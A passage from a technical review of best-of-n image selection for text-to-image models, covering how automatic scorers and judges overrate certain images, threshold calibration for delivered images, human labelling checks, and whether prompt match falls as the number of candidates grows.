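|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judge | 78.9 | 89.7 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language judge | 95.0 | 95.0 | 34.7 | 18.8 |

These rates account for the misleading comparisons. If a share q of the images is correct, and the judge passes a share a of the correct images and b of the wrong ones, its pass rate is

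a · q + b · (1 − q)

The vision-language judge passes about 77% of both the selected images and the fine-tuned model's images. Correct images account for about 67 percentage points of the pass rate for the selected images and 72 for the fine-tuned model, and wrong images account for the remaining 10 and 5. The extra false passes among the selected images cancel the fine-tuned model's real lead.

A judge with the same a and b for both systems would report the true difference multiplied by (a − b). That shrinks the difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. A judge can enlarge or reverse the difference only if its error rates differ between the two systems.

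Error rates can differ even when no scorer has chosen the images. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports human counts of objects, or parts of objects, in 6,240 generated images and compares automatic judges with those counts on 2,280 of the images. Every combination of judge and instructions showed a smaller difference between two generators than people did, by 7.5 to 25.0 points. When the researchers added a third generator, all four setups they tested reversed the human ranking of one pair of generators.

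Bhatnagar's vision-language judge passed 34.7% of the wrong selected images but only 18.8% of the wrong fine-tuned ones. Bhatnagar suggests that because the scorer had already preferred each selected image to 15 others, the remaining faults were ones that vision-language models tend to miss. This is plausible, but the two groups also come from different models and different kinds of prompt. Going by the published percentages, prompts that specify a position account for 40 of the 118 wrong selected images but only 11 of the 96 wrong fine-tuned ones. On these prompts, selection scored 36.7 points below fine-tuning when people judged the images, but only 6.3 points below when the vision-language judge did. The judge may therefore have passed a larger share of the wrong selected images partly because it is generally weak at judging positions. A cleaner test would compare how often it passes wrong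 selected images and wrong unselected images from the same model, for the same prompts.

Replacing the judge with a similar model did not help much. The scorer and the vision-language judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, so Bhatnagar tried Idefics3-8B, which another group built around a Llama model. It passed 32.2% of the wrong images the scorer had selected and 17.7% of the wrong images from the fine-tuned model. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, passed 33.1% and 14.6%. Raising the pass mark from 0.50 to 0.82 in the second check didn't help much either, lowering the share of wrong selected images that passed from 40.9% to 40.0%.

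The detector judge's main error was to reject correct images, and it did so more often for selected images than for fine-tuned ones. On prompts that mention a colour, it passed 81.8% of the correct fine-tuned images but only 60.7% of the correct selected ones. On other prompts, the difference was 4.8 points. The fine-tuning reward used the same colour classifier as the judge, but this seems to explain only part of the difference. When Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with one trained elsewhere, the difference on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to draw colours that this type of check recognizes easily, but the study did not test this.

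The official GenEval program had the same bias. On the 258 prompts with objects it can recognise, selection trailed by 10.9 points in the first check when GenEval scored the images, but by 5.8 when people judged them. Using GenEval to compare selection with a model fine-tuned on GenEval's reward therefore probably favours the fine-tuned model.

### Missing images and missed images

Someone who sees only the delivered image can't tell whether the scorer overlooked a correct candidate or had none to choose. Bhatnagar's third human check separated these cases for sets of eight images from the original model. Labellers looked through each set, one image at a time, until they found a correct one. They succeeded for 79.1% of prompts, the same share for which a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct.

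Bhatnagar also used the two automatic judges to choose from the same eight images, taking the first image that both passed. People rated the chosen image correct for 69.8% of prompts. For 37 prompts, the eight images included a correct one, but the judges did not select one.

The result depends heavily on whether the prompt asks for a position. On the 319 prompts that do not, the first three images included a correct one about as often as a single fine-tuned image was correct (76.2% against 75.9%). On the 79 position prompts, labellers found a correct image among all eight only 51.9% of the time, so even a perfect scorer could not have matched the fine-tuned model, whose single image was correct 92.4% of the time. In the other two checks, selection with the ordinary scorer was likewise about level with fine-tuning on prompts without a position, and 37 to 39 points behind on prompts with one.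 The overall gap of 5.5 points therefore depends heavily on how many position prompts the test contains.

The eight-image search may overstate the original model's performance, because labellers had up to eight chances to pass a wrong image by mistake, compared with one for the fine-tuned model.

The study has other limits. Three people, none of them the author, made its 6,371 labels, but two researchers did nearly all the work in the human checks, and most images received only one label. Those two agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both labelled in the first check, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results. But the checks share the same prompts and stored images, so they are not fully independent. The prompts also use the wording that the fine-tuned model was trained on, which may favour that model. Bhatnagar repeated the main comparison on another generator, FLUX.1-dev,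 but without human labels. Bhatnagar also measured the images' looks only with automatic scores, and the LAION aesthetic predictor gave about 5.4 to both the selected and the fine-tuned images.

### A pass threshold for delivered images

Some systems deliver an image only if it passes a threshold and otherwise return nothing. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains why setting this threshold by testing single candidates does not control the loss of the images that users receive, where a higher loss means a worse match to the prompt. In such a test, an engineer chooses a threshold at which the candidates that pass have an acceptable average loss.

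For a given prompt, let q be the chance that one candidate passes and L the average loss of the candidates that pass. Let A be the chance that the whole procedure delivers an image and D the average loss of the image that it delivers. With E for the average over prompts,

risk of a passing candidate = E[q · L] / E[q]

risk of a delivered image = E[A · D] / E[A]

Search changes how often each prompt receives an image, so A replaces q in the formula. It can also change which passing image the user gets, so D replaces L.

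To see how much the first change can matter, suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. For easy prompts, 80% of candidates pass, and those that pass have an average loss of 0.05. For hard prompts, only 5% pass, with an average loss of 0.80. The average loss across all passing candidates is then 0.09, because nearly all of them come from easy prompts. If the system instead makes up to 16 attempts per prompt and delivers the first image that passes, it delivers an image for practically every easy prompt and for 56% of the hard ones. The average loss of delivered images rises to 0.32 because many more of them come from hard prompts, even though the threshold and the scorer's accuracy on each prompt have not changed.

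Yin and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev with 800 prompts from GenEval 2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark. They used 400 to set thresholds and the other 400 for testing. The scorer was Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B. Each estimated the probability that an image met each requirement in the prompt. The loss was 1 minus the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a loss of 0.31 doesn't mean that 31% of images were wrong.

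The target was an average loss of at most 0.30. With thresholds set on single candidates, the delivered images had these losses:

| Maximum number of candidates | First passing image delivered | Best-of-n, if the winner passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.195 |
| 8 | 0.278 | 0.227 |
| 16 | 0.310 | 0.225 |

The rise to 0.310 occurred in the system that delivers the first passing image, not in best-of-n. With 16 candidates, the shift in which prompts received images added 0.108 to that system's loss. Differences in which image each prompt received had no clear effect (−0.009), as expected, because the first image to pass is a random passing image. Best-of-n delivered images for the same additional prompts, but picking the highest-scoring candidate for each one lowered the loss by 0.094, which offset most of the increase.

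The judge usually rated the scorer's top choice above a random passing image. But the scorer and the judge were an older and a newer model from the same family and used the same kind of questions, so some of the apparent benefit could come from faults that both missed.

The method that Yin and colleagues propose, SHIP, sets the threshold on delivered images instead. It runs the complete procedure on the 400 calibration prompts at many possible thresholds, and the judge measures the loss of whatever each run delivers. SHIP then picks the loosest threshold at which the average loss plus a safety margin stays within the target. The margin is

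√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of delivered images and δ, here 0.10, is the accepted chance that the true risk exceeds the bound. With 175 delivered images the margin is 0.08.

With up to 16 candidates, SHIP lowered the loss from 0.310 to 0.162 for the system that delivers the first passing image, and from 0.225 to 0.166 for best-of-16. It also reduced the share of prompts for which the first system delivered an image, from 57.3% to 43.8%. Hard prompts accounted for most of this drop. In a breakdown by complexity, the system delivered an image for 66% of prompts with three or four requirements but only 5% of those with nine or ten.

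The drop from 0.310 to 0.162 overstates the value of testing the whole procedure, because the original threshold had another flaw. To set it, the researchers pooled all 16 candidates from each prompt and treated these 6,400 images as independent, which makes the safety margin too small. Yin and colleagues point this out and report that using one candidate per prompt instead gives a loss of 0.196, with coverage of 47.3%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without calibrating on delivered images. The loss of 0.310 is also not clearly above the target, since its 95% interval runs from 0.267 to 0.355. The formula shows that the mismatch can be large, but the experiment gives only modest evidence that it is large in practice once the pooling error is fixed.

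The thresholds behind these results also lack a formal guarantee, because the margin doesn't account for trying many thresholds and picking one. A stricter version of SHIP that does account for this kept the measured loss within the target in all 200 random splits of the prompts, but coverage fell further, to 39.1% on average.

A human audit supports the direction of the result. Two annotators checked the images that the system delivered with the pooled threshold and with SHIP, without knowing which was which, and a further review settled their disagreements. The share of images with at least one failed or uncertain requirement was 38.0% (87 of 229) with the pooled threshold and 28.0% (49 of 175) with SHIP. The number of fault-free images also fell, from 142 to 126. Whether avoiding 38 faulty images is worth losing 16 good ones depends on the application. The guarantee covers only loss as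 the automatic judge measures it, so faults that the judge misses don't count towards the limit.

### Choosing a judge and checking by hand

The evidence supports using a different kind of judge from the scorer. When the comparison includes a fine-tuned model, the judge should also differ from the reward used to fine-tune it, as Bhatnagar recommends. If the scorer queries a vision-language model about the whole image, another vision-language model is a weak check, even one from a different developer.

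Research on text models gives further reason not to assume that a scorer from a different developer will make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports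 correlated errors across two kinds of text judge.

Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an image is good. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) shows this with images that people had already rated. For each of 300 prompts about life in different countries, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose one of three or four images without seeing the ratings. Its choices had an average rating for prompt match of 0.770 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.730 for random choice and 0.929 for always choosing the best image. On the 59 prompts where a second, weaker model made the same choice, the first model's choices were 0.060 worse than random, while on the other prompts they were 0.064 better. Both models tended to choose images shown early, so they often agreed for reasons unrelated to quality. An ordinary scorer rates each image separately and doesn't have this bias,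 but any bias it shares with the judge can produce the same false agreement.

Combining judges with opposite biases isn't reliable either. Averaging the differences from Bhatnagar's two judges gives −5.2 points in the first check, close to the human result of −5.5, but −3.4 in the second, about half the human result of −6.5.

The remaining option is to check selected images by hand. Bhatnagar's procedure is a good model. It hides the source of each image and gives both images for a prompt to the same person, so that a strict labeller affects both systems equally. The sample needs to be fairly large. An early comparison on 80 prompts gave a difference of −1.3 points with an interval from −8.8 to +6.3, which is too wide to detect a gap of five or six points. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts.

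If labelling every delivered image costs too much, people can label a random sample and use it to correct the automatic judge. Solving the earlier formula for the true share of correct images gives

q = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

The error rates a and b must come from images that the same scorer selected. In Bhatnagar's first check, the vision-language judge passed 77.1% of the selected images. The formula lowers this to about 70%, in line with the human labels, when it uses the judge's error rates on selected images. Using the judge's error rates on the fine-tuned model's images instead gives 76.5%, which leaves nearly all of the judge's error uncorrected.

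## Which images do the scorers overrate?

Studies have found that scorers often overrate several kinds of image, including those that contradict the prompt, look typical, look attractive or contain badly drawn objects. Only some of these studies ran best-of-n. The others mostly compared pairs of images built to expose one scoring error, so their error rates don't show how often that error determines which image a user gets.

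### Images that contradict the prompt

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a paper about generating candidates more efficiently, gives an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". Several scorers each picked an image, and ImageReward then scored all the picks. ImageReward gave its own pick by far the highest score, although the image contained a banana. Perhaps the word "banana" in a prompt raises the score of any image that shows one, even when the prompt says "without".

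This is one example, so it gives no error rate. Rawal and colleagues also suspect overoptimisation because the average ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat. But a flat score doesn't show that quality fell, and the plateau may be specific to their setup. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025), which used a different generator, the winning ImageReward score still rose from 1.41 with 54 candidates to 1.52 with 390.

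HPSv3 can make a similar mistake about style, though the evidence is again only one pair of images. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026) shows two images for a prompt that asked for a White House hallway in the style of vintage black-and-white film. HPSv3 gave the colour image 10.95 and the black-and-white image 9.28.

### Typical images that get a detail wrong

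Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether scorers favour typical subjects even when the image gets something else wrong. One test prompt describes an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Both animals fit the prompt, so only the branch makes the second image incorrect. A scorer fails if it gives the incorrect image an equal or higher score.

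Roy and colleagues built the benchmark by having language models write descriptions and three image generators draw them. Two vision-language models then checked each image against its description, and 45,400 pairs remained after this check. The correct and wrong images had nearly identical average scores on automatic measures of visual quality, so better rendering is unlikely to explain the results. The table covers 900 pairs that people also judged.

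| Correct image chosen (%) | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| HPSv2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| GPT-5, asked to judge correctness | 56 | 51 | 54 |

A scorer that failed to notice the incorrect detail and had no bias towards typical subjects would be right about half the time. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, so something about the typical images must have raised their scores. The results for ImageReward, VQAScore and GPT-5 are harder to interpret, because these scorers may have missed many of the details. Ties also counted as failures, so a scorer that often gave both images the same score would look worse than it is. Testing the same errors in pairs with equally typical subjects would help separate these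 explanations.

For pictures of people, "typical" means matching a common social association, such as one between a nationality or religion and wealth or intellect. Roy and colleagues do not claim that some groups are inherently more typical than others.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how much this bias affects best-of-n, because its correct images came from descriptions that named the unusual subject. A generator asked only for "an animal" near a pond would rarely draw a cockroach, so nearly all the candidates would show typical animals anyway. The bias matters more when a generator draws both typical and unusual subjects for the same prompt.

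### Looks rewarded over content

Riise and colleagues measured how the choice of scorer affects prompt match in actual best-of-n selection. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, rather than removing noise step by step. For each prompt from the benchmark T2I-CompBench++, they used each scorer to select the best of 195 images. The benchmark's automatic graders then scored the selected images only on how well they matched their prompts, with higher scores meaning a better match.

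| Selected by | Colour | Texture | Shape | Number | Position | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

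Using the aesthetic predictor to pick the best of 195 images, instead of generating only one, didn't improve prompt match in any category and slightly reduced it for colour, texture and position. Selecting for looks would leave match unchanged if the two were unrelated, so the best-looking images here seem to have matched their prompts slightly less often. On 200 other prompts, the same kind of selection raised the average aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.08 while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68.

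For example, from 390 candidates for the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor picked an attractive image with no ring. The other scorers picked images that matched the prompt better but had badly drawn hands.

ImageReward improved colour, shape and texture more than any other scorer in the table, but it barely improved position. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts, raised the position score from 0.26 to 0.36, so the generator was producing images with better layouts that ImageReward failed to select.

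Scorers trained on preferences also reward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes in 100 portraits, one at a time and at different strengths, and scored all 16,000 resulting images against the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the HPSv2.1 score, 0.64 with PickScore and 0.52 with HPSv3, and no other attribute correlated more strongly with any of these three. For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30.

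Whether this counts as overrating depends on what quality means. People may prefer an attractive face when the prompt asks only for a face. But if quality means prompt match or technical fidelity, the extra score is an error. Mannering and colleagues report that generation steered by preference scores can override an explicit request for an unattractive face. In one example, four scorers, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5 above an unattractive one from the much newer GPT-Image-2, despite visible flaws in the older model's image.

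People share this bias, so human evaluation may not reveal it. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when they were asked to judge image fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

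Strong colours can raise scores too. In a small test with 20 real photographs, *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that increasing the saturation raised the scores that preference models gave in most cases. HPSv2 also gave higher scores to images made with a high guidance scale, even when image quality had begun to decline. A higher guidance scale strengthens the prompt's influence on the image and can oversaturate the colours. Best-of-n normally uses the same guidance scale for every candidate, so this bias can affect the choice only through differences in colour between seeds.

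### Cultural and demographic defaults

An image can include everything a prompt asks for and still rely on a stereotype. In Seo's test with 300 prompts about life in different countries, an average of 12.5% of annotators saw a stereotype in a randomly chosen image. The average was 14.8% for images chosen by Qwen3-VL-4B, even though the model was instructed to avoid unsupported stereotypes.

This is weak evidence of a bias towards stereotypes. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 4.5 points, but it includes zero after correction for the three kinds of cultural error that Seo tested. With the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the increase was 1.6 points and not clearly different from zero. One version of CLIP raised the stereotype rating by 2.6 points (0.6 to 4.6), and a smaller version raised it by only 0.3. With the larger CLIP, annotators also reported missing something the prompt explicitly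 requested less often, by 11.3 points, so an image can match its prompt better and still be more stereotyped.

Much of the 4B model's increase in stereotype ratings came from favoring Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the generator whose images had the highest ratings. The model picked that generator's images for 41.3% of prompts, compared with 27.6% for random choice. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't have this source of bias because all its candidates come from one generator.

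The 4B model's preference for images shown early was a much larger bias. It chose the first image 48.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random choice. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, the human rating of the image it chose was 0, 0.50 or 0.83, depending on the order of the same three images. The 8B model chose the first image 27.3% of the time, so not all vision-language models have this bias.

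Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, compared scores for images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, while CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. When the prompt named an occupation, scores also tended to follow the share of women in that occupation in the United States. If the generator varies race or gender between seeds, the images best-of-n keeps could therefore include some groups more often than the full set of generated images does, though these comparisons don't show by how much.

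### What scorers accept under stronger pressure

Fine-tuning and direct optimisation can find high-scoring images that best-of-n would almost never return, because the unmodified generator rarely or never produces them. If one in 10,000 generated images is of this kind, a set of 96 candidates will include one only about 1% of the time. Experiments with these methods therefore show errors that a scorer could make, but not how often those errors affect best-of-n.

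Abdel Magid and colleagues used the method from *ReNO*, which repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the score and leaves the generator unchanged. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimising for HPSv2 or ImageReward changed the apparent race of many of the people shown. More than 80% of the images that had shown Black people were afterwards classified as showing White people, although the prompts did not mention race. Best-of-n could in principle find similar images among random seeds, but this method searches for them far more efficiently.

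Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generator Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Training on HPSv2 scores led to oversaturated colours, and training on an object detector's score led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward they tried, the images often had structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

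However, the training did not always make images less realistic. When Janus-Pro was trained on HPSv2 scores, GPT-4o's realism rating of its images fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the larger model but rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the smaller one. The faults are stronger evidence that the scorers fail to penalise bad drawing than that optimising for them always makes drawing worse.

Hong and colleagues also tested the scorers directly, which is more relevant to best-of-n, using 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible fault. ImageReward gave the faulty image the higher score in 31% of pairs, HPSv2 in 47% and the LAION aesthetic predictor in 58%. If HPSv2 did equally badly on a generator's ordinary output, choosing the highest-scoring image would do little to reduce such faults. The pairs were hand-picked, though, so the rates may differ for ordinary candidates.

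Lim and Gandelsman trained a language model to control the settings of an unchanged image generator. In one version, the language model rewrote the prompt at different stages of denoising, and its reward was the HPSv3 score of the finished image. With FLUX.1-dev, the resulting images beat those made with the original prompt in 67.5% of comparisons scored by HPSv3, but in only 12.5% of those judged by Gemini on both prompt match and looks. They found that the trained model ignored small but important details in the prompt in favour of attractive images.

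Training on HPSv3 did not always have this effect. When the language model controlled only Stable Diffusion 3.5's negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, the new images won 73.8% of the time according to HPSv3 and 57.3% according to Gemini. Rewriting the main prompt is riskier because the language model can remove what the user asked for. Best-of-n uses the original prompt for every candidate, but it can still pick an image in which the generator left something out.

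## Does quality fall as the number of candidates grows?

In the most detailed measurements so far, the share of images that match their prompt rises with the number of candidates (n) and then levels off. The clearest declines are in properties the scorer doesn't measure, such as variety across images. In theory, quality can rise and then fall, but few researchers have measured it at enough values of n to find a peak.

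The table lists the main experiments. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, used the same model to choose and judge the images, so their curve should be interpreted differently from the others.

| Study | Generator | Scorer | Candidates | Judge | Result as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward, PickScore | 16, 64, 256 | Published example images | Worse images in some examples |
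| Ma and colleagues, ImageNet | SiT-XL | Classifiers built on DINO or CLIP | 2 to 256 | Statistics on 50,000 images | Less variety, but no sign of worse single images |
| Ma and colleagues, DrawBench | FLUX.1-dev | Aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward, or all three | Up to 96 | Other scorers and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better overall, slightly worse in what the scorer ignores |
| Bhatnagar | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Mainly InternVL3.5-8B | 1 to 32, or 128 on hard prompts | Two automatic judges, and people at some values of n | Better match, then a plateau |
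| Wang and Ying | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 to 128 | The same Qwen3-VL-8B | Higher ratings throughout |

### Examples of a fall with up to 256 candidates

Kim and colleagues gave an early demonstration that choosing from more candidates can lead to a worse image. For each of 90 prompts, they picked the highest-scoring images out of 16, 64 and 256. In their published examples, the images picked using BLIP-2, a general vision-language model not trained on human preferences, get visibly worse as the number of candidates grows. In the larger sets, some of the images with the highest CLIP scores look less realistic, and some with the highest ImageReward scores show objects partly out of view.

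A few examples can't show how often this happens. People rated the selected images for prompt match and image quality, but only to compare scorers at the same n, so their ratings don't show whether 256 candidates gave better or worse images than 16.

The same study also suggests which prompts are likely to show a fall in prompt match. When the prompt asked for two of an object, ImageReward ranked a matching image above a mismatched one more than half the time for all 25 kinds of object. When the prompt asked for six, it did so less than half the time for 12 of the 25, and only 14% of the time for airplanes. Drawing more candidates for such prompts would probably make a matching result less likely, even if the average over all prompts kept rising. Some of these figures may be unreliable, because each prompt had only 50 images and probably few of them showed exactly six objects.

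### Less variety without worse images

Ma and colleagues found a more systematic decline, but in a whole collection of images. Their generator, SiT-XL, draws one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photo collection, such as a breed of dog, and takes no written prompt. For each image, they drew up to 256 candidates and kept the one with the highest classifier score for the requested category. They then calculated four statistics over 50,000 selected images:

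- Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the average features of the generated images, and how those features vary, with those of real photos. Lower is better.
- Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the collection covers many categories.
- Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real photos.
- Recall is the share of real photos that resemble some generated image, so it falls when the generated images cover less of the real variety.

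As the number of candidates (n) grew, Inception Score and precision kept rising while recall fell. FID got worse past a certain n. The paper plots these results without printing the values.

The rise in precision suggests that single images became more realistic, or at least not less realistic. Inception Score is weaker evidence because it rewards confident classification, which is close to what the scorer selected for. Ma and colleagues attribute the worse FID mainly to lost variety.

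Variety can disappear quickly even if every image is equally good. Suppose 30% of a generator's dog pictures show the dog from the side and the rest from the front, and the scorer always scores front views slightly higher. Best-of-4 keeps a side view only if all four candidates are side views, so the share of side views falls from 30% to 0.8% (0.3⁴). The size of the score difference doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

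The loss comes from scoring each image on its own. When Ma and colleagues instead chose images to improve the FID of the whole collection, FID improved with more search. Two other search methods, which refine candidates in small steps, also lost less variety than independent draws, though one of them had the same problem when its steps were large.

This loss of variety affects a user who asks for several pictures of a dog, or a service that would end up giving all its users front views, but not someone who wants one good picture. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety. Bhatnagar estimated that 32 unselected images for one prompt were equivalent to about 4.3 clearly different images with the original generator and 3.1 with the fine-tuned one.

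### Gains in one aspect and losses in another

For each of the 200 written prompts in DrawBench, a general-purpose set, Ma and colleagues chose from 96 FLUX.1-dev images. Choosing by the aesthetic predictor lowered the average CLIPScore by about 3%, and choosing by CLIPScore lowered the average aesthetic score by about 2%, the same trade-off described earlier.

Gemini 1.5 Flash still rated images selected by the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore above unselected ones. It scored each image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The average was 84.3 without selection, 86.0 with the aesthetic predictor and 86.2 with CLIPScore. These results cover only selection from 96 candidates and no selection, so they don't show whether the overall rating had already peaked with fewer candidates.

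Intermediate values are available for a combined scorer, which averages an image's ranks under the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward. The table shows two of Gemini's five ratings for FLUX.1-dev and a smaller generator, PixArt-Σ.

| Candidates | FLUX.1-dev, accuracy to prompt | FLUX.1-dev, visual quality | PixArt-Σ, accuracy to prompt | PixArt-Σ, visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
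| No selection | 89.4 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| 16 | 92.0 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| 64 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 92.5 |

Prompt match kept improving up to 64 candidates, while visual quality hardly changed. Visual quality was rated 93, so it had little room to improve but could have fallen a lot. Its stability is therefore some evidence that the combined scorer didn't make the images look worse, although the ratings come from only one model.

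On T2I-CompBench, choosing from 64 FLUX.1-dev images by looks alone lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. Riise and colleagues found a similar fall with a different generator. The effect varied by type of prompt, and the position score rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.26.

### A plateau in prompt match

Bhatnagar provides the most detailed evidence on prompt match. An image counted as correct only if both automatic judges passed it. By that standard, a single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts. With 16 candidates, accuracy rose to 46.5% using PickScore, 47.2% using CLIPScore and 58.8% using the vision-language scorer. A perfect scorer, which would select a correct image whenever there was one, would reach 75.6%. The vision-language scorer therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement and PickScore about 15%.

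Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 32 raised the vision-language scorer's accuracy only to 60.3%. Bhatnagar then tested up to 128 candidates on 156 hard prompts, which either the original or the fine-tuned model got right at most 4 times in 32. A single image from the original model was correct for 5.4% of these prompts. Accuracy with the scorer rose until about 120 candidates and then stayed flat, ending at 30.9%. A perfect scorer would have reached 76.9%, so the vision-language scorer increasingly missed correct images among the candidates.

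The only decline larger than a tenth of a point was on the 140 prompts that include objects not covered by GenEval's detector. Accuracy on these prompts peaked at 20 candidates and was 0.6 points lower at 32. That difference amounts to less than one prompt and could easily be due to chance. Each prompt had only 32 stored images, so the figure for 20 candidates averages over many possible sets, while the figure for 32 depends on a single image per prompt. Measuring a decline from the highest point of a bumpy curve also tends to exaggerate it.

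A real fall, if there is one, is more likely to appear on the prompts with unfamiliar objects than on the hard prompts. A badly overrated image lowers accuracy only if it displaces a correct image. On the hard prompts, about 95% of single images are wrong, so an overrated image will often displace another wrong one. On the prompts with unfamiliar objects, a single image is correct 67.1% of the time and best-of-16 is correct 82.3% of the time, so an overrated image is more likely to displace a correct one. The flat curve on hard prompts therefore doesn't prove that badly overrated images are rare.

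The check for a decline also covers only the vision-language scorer. PickScore and other preference scorers reward visual appeal as well, and quality could peak at a smaller number of candidates with them.

Selection also helped with other generators, but these results don't give a full curve of quality against the number of candidates. With FLUX.1-dev, best-of-16 raised accuracy from 46.0% to 62.1%. Bhatnagar also cites an experiment in which a vision-language scorer chose from 2,048 images and raised the GenEval score of the generator SANA 1.5 from 0.81 to 0.96. The score might still have been higher with fewer than 2,048 images.

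### What people saw as n grew

People judged the selected images at several values of n in only one of Bhatnagar's experiments. This was the one in which the system delivered the first image that both automatic judges passed, or the very first image if none passed. The share that people found correct kept rising:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people (%) | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 74.4 |

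This selection rule applies less selection pressure than ordinary best-of-n. Once an image passes, further candidates change nothing, whereas with an ordinary scorer, a later candidate can still replace the chosen image by scoring higher. The steady rise therefore doesn't rule out a fall in quality with an ordinary scorer.

The experiment also shows that using the same models as scorer and judge can be misleading. Between 1 and 16 candidates, accuracy rose by 34 points according to the automatic judges, from 41.2% to 75.6%, but by only 15 points according to people. Part of the difference arose because the judges rejected many correct images, which made the starting accuracy look too low. They also passed some incorrect images, especially for prompts that specify a position, where about one in five of the selected images they passed was wrong.

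People judged the ordinary vision-language scorer's selections only at 16 candidates. In two separate checks, they rated 70.4% and 71.1% of the selected images correct, well above the 58.0% for single images. Selecting from 16 candidates therefore improves prompt match on average, but these results don't show whether people would see quality fall at 64 or 128.

### A curve that cannot fall

Wang and Ying went up to 128 candidates on the 800 prompts of GenEval 2. As in the study by Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gave each image a rating between 0 and 1, based on separate questions about the prompt's requirements. The system delivered the image with the highest rating, and the same rating measured its quality:

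| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

An extra candidate either raises the highest rating or leaves it unchanged, so this curve would rise even if the images got worse, and it can't be evidence against overoptimisation. The highest rating still rises by about 0.06 between 64 and 128 candidates, so the generator keeps producing images that Qwen3-VL-8B rates more highly.

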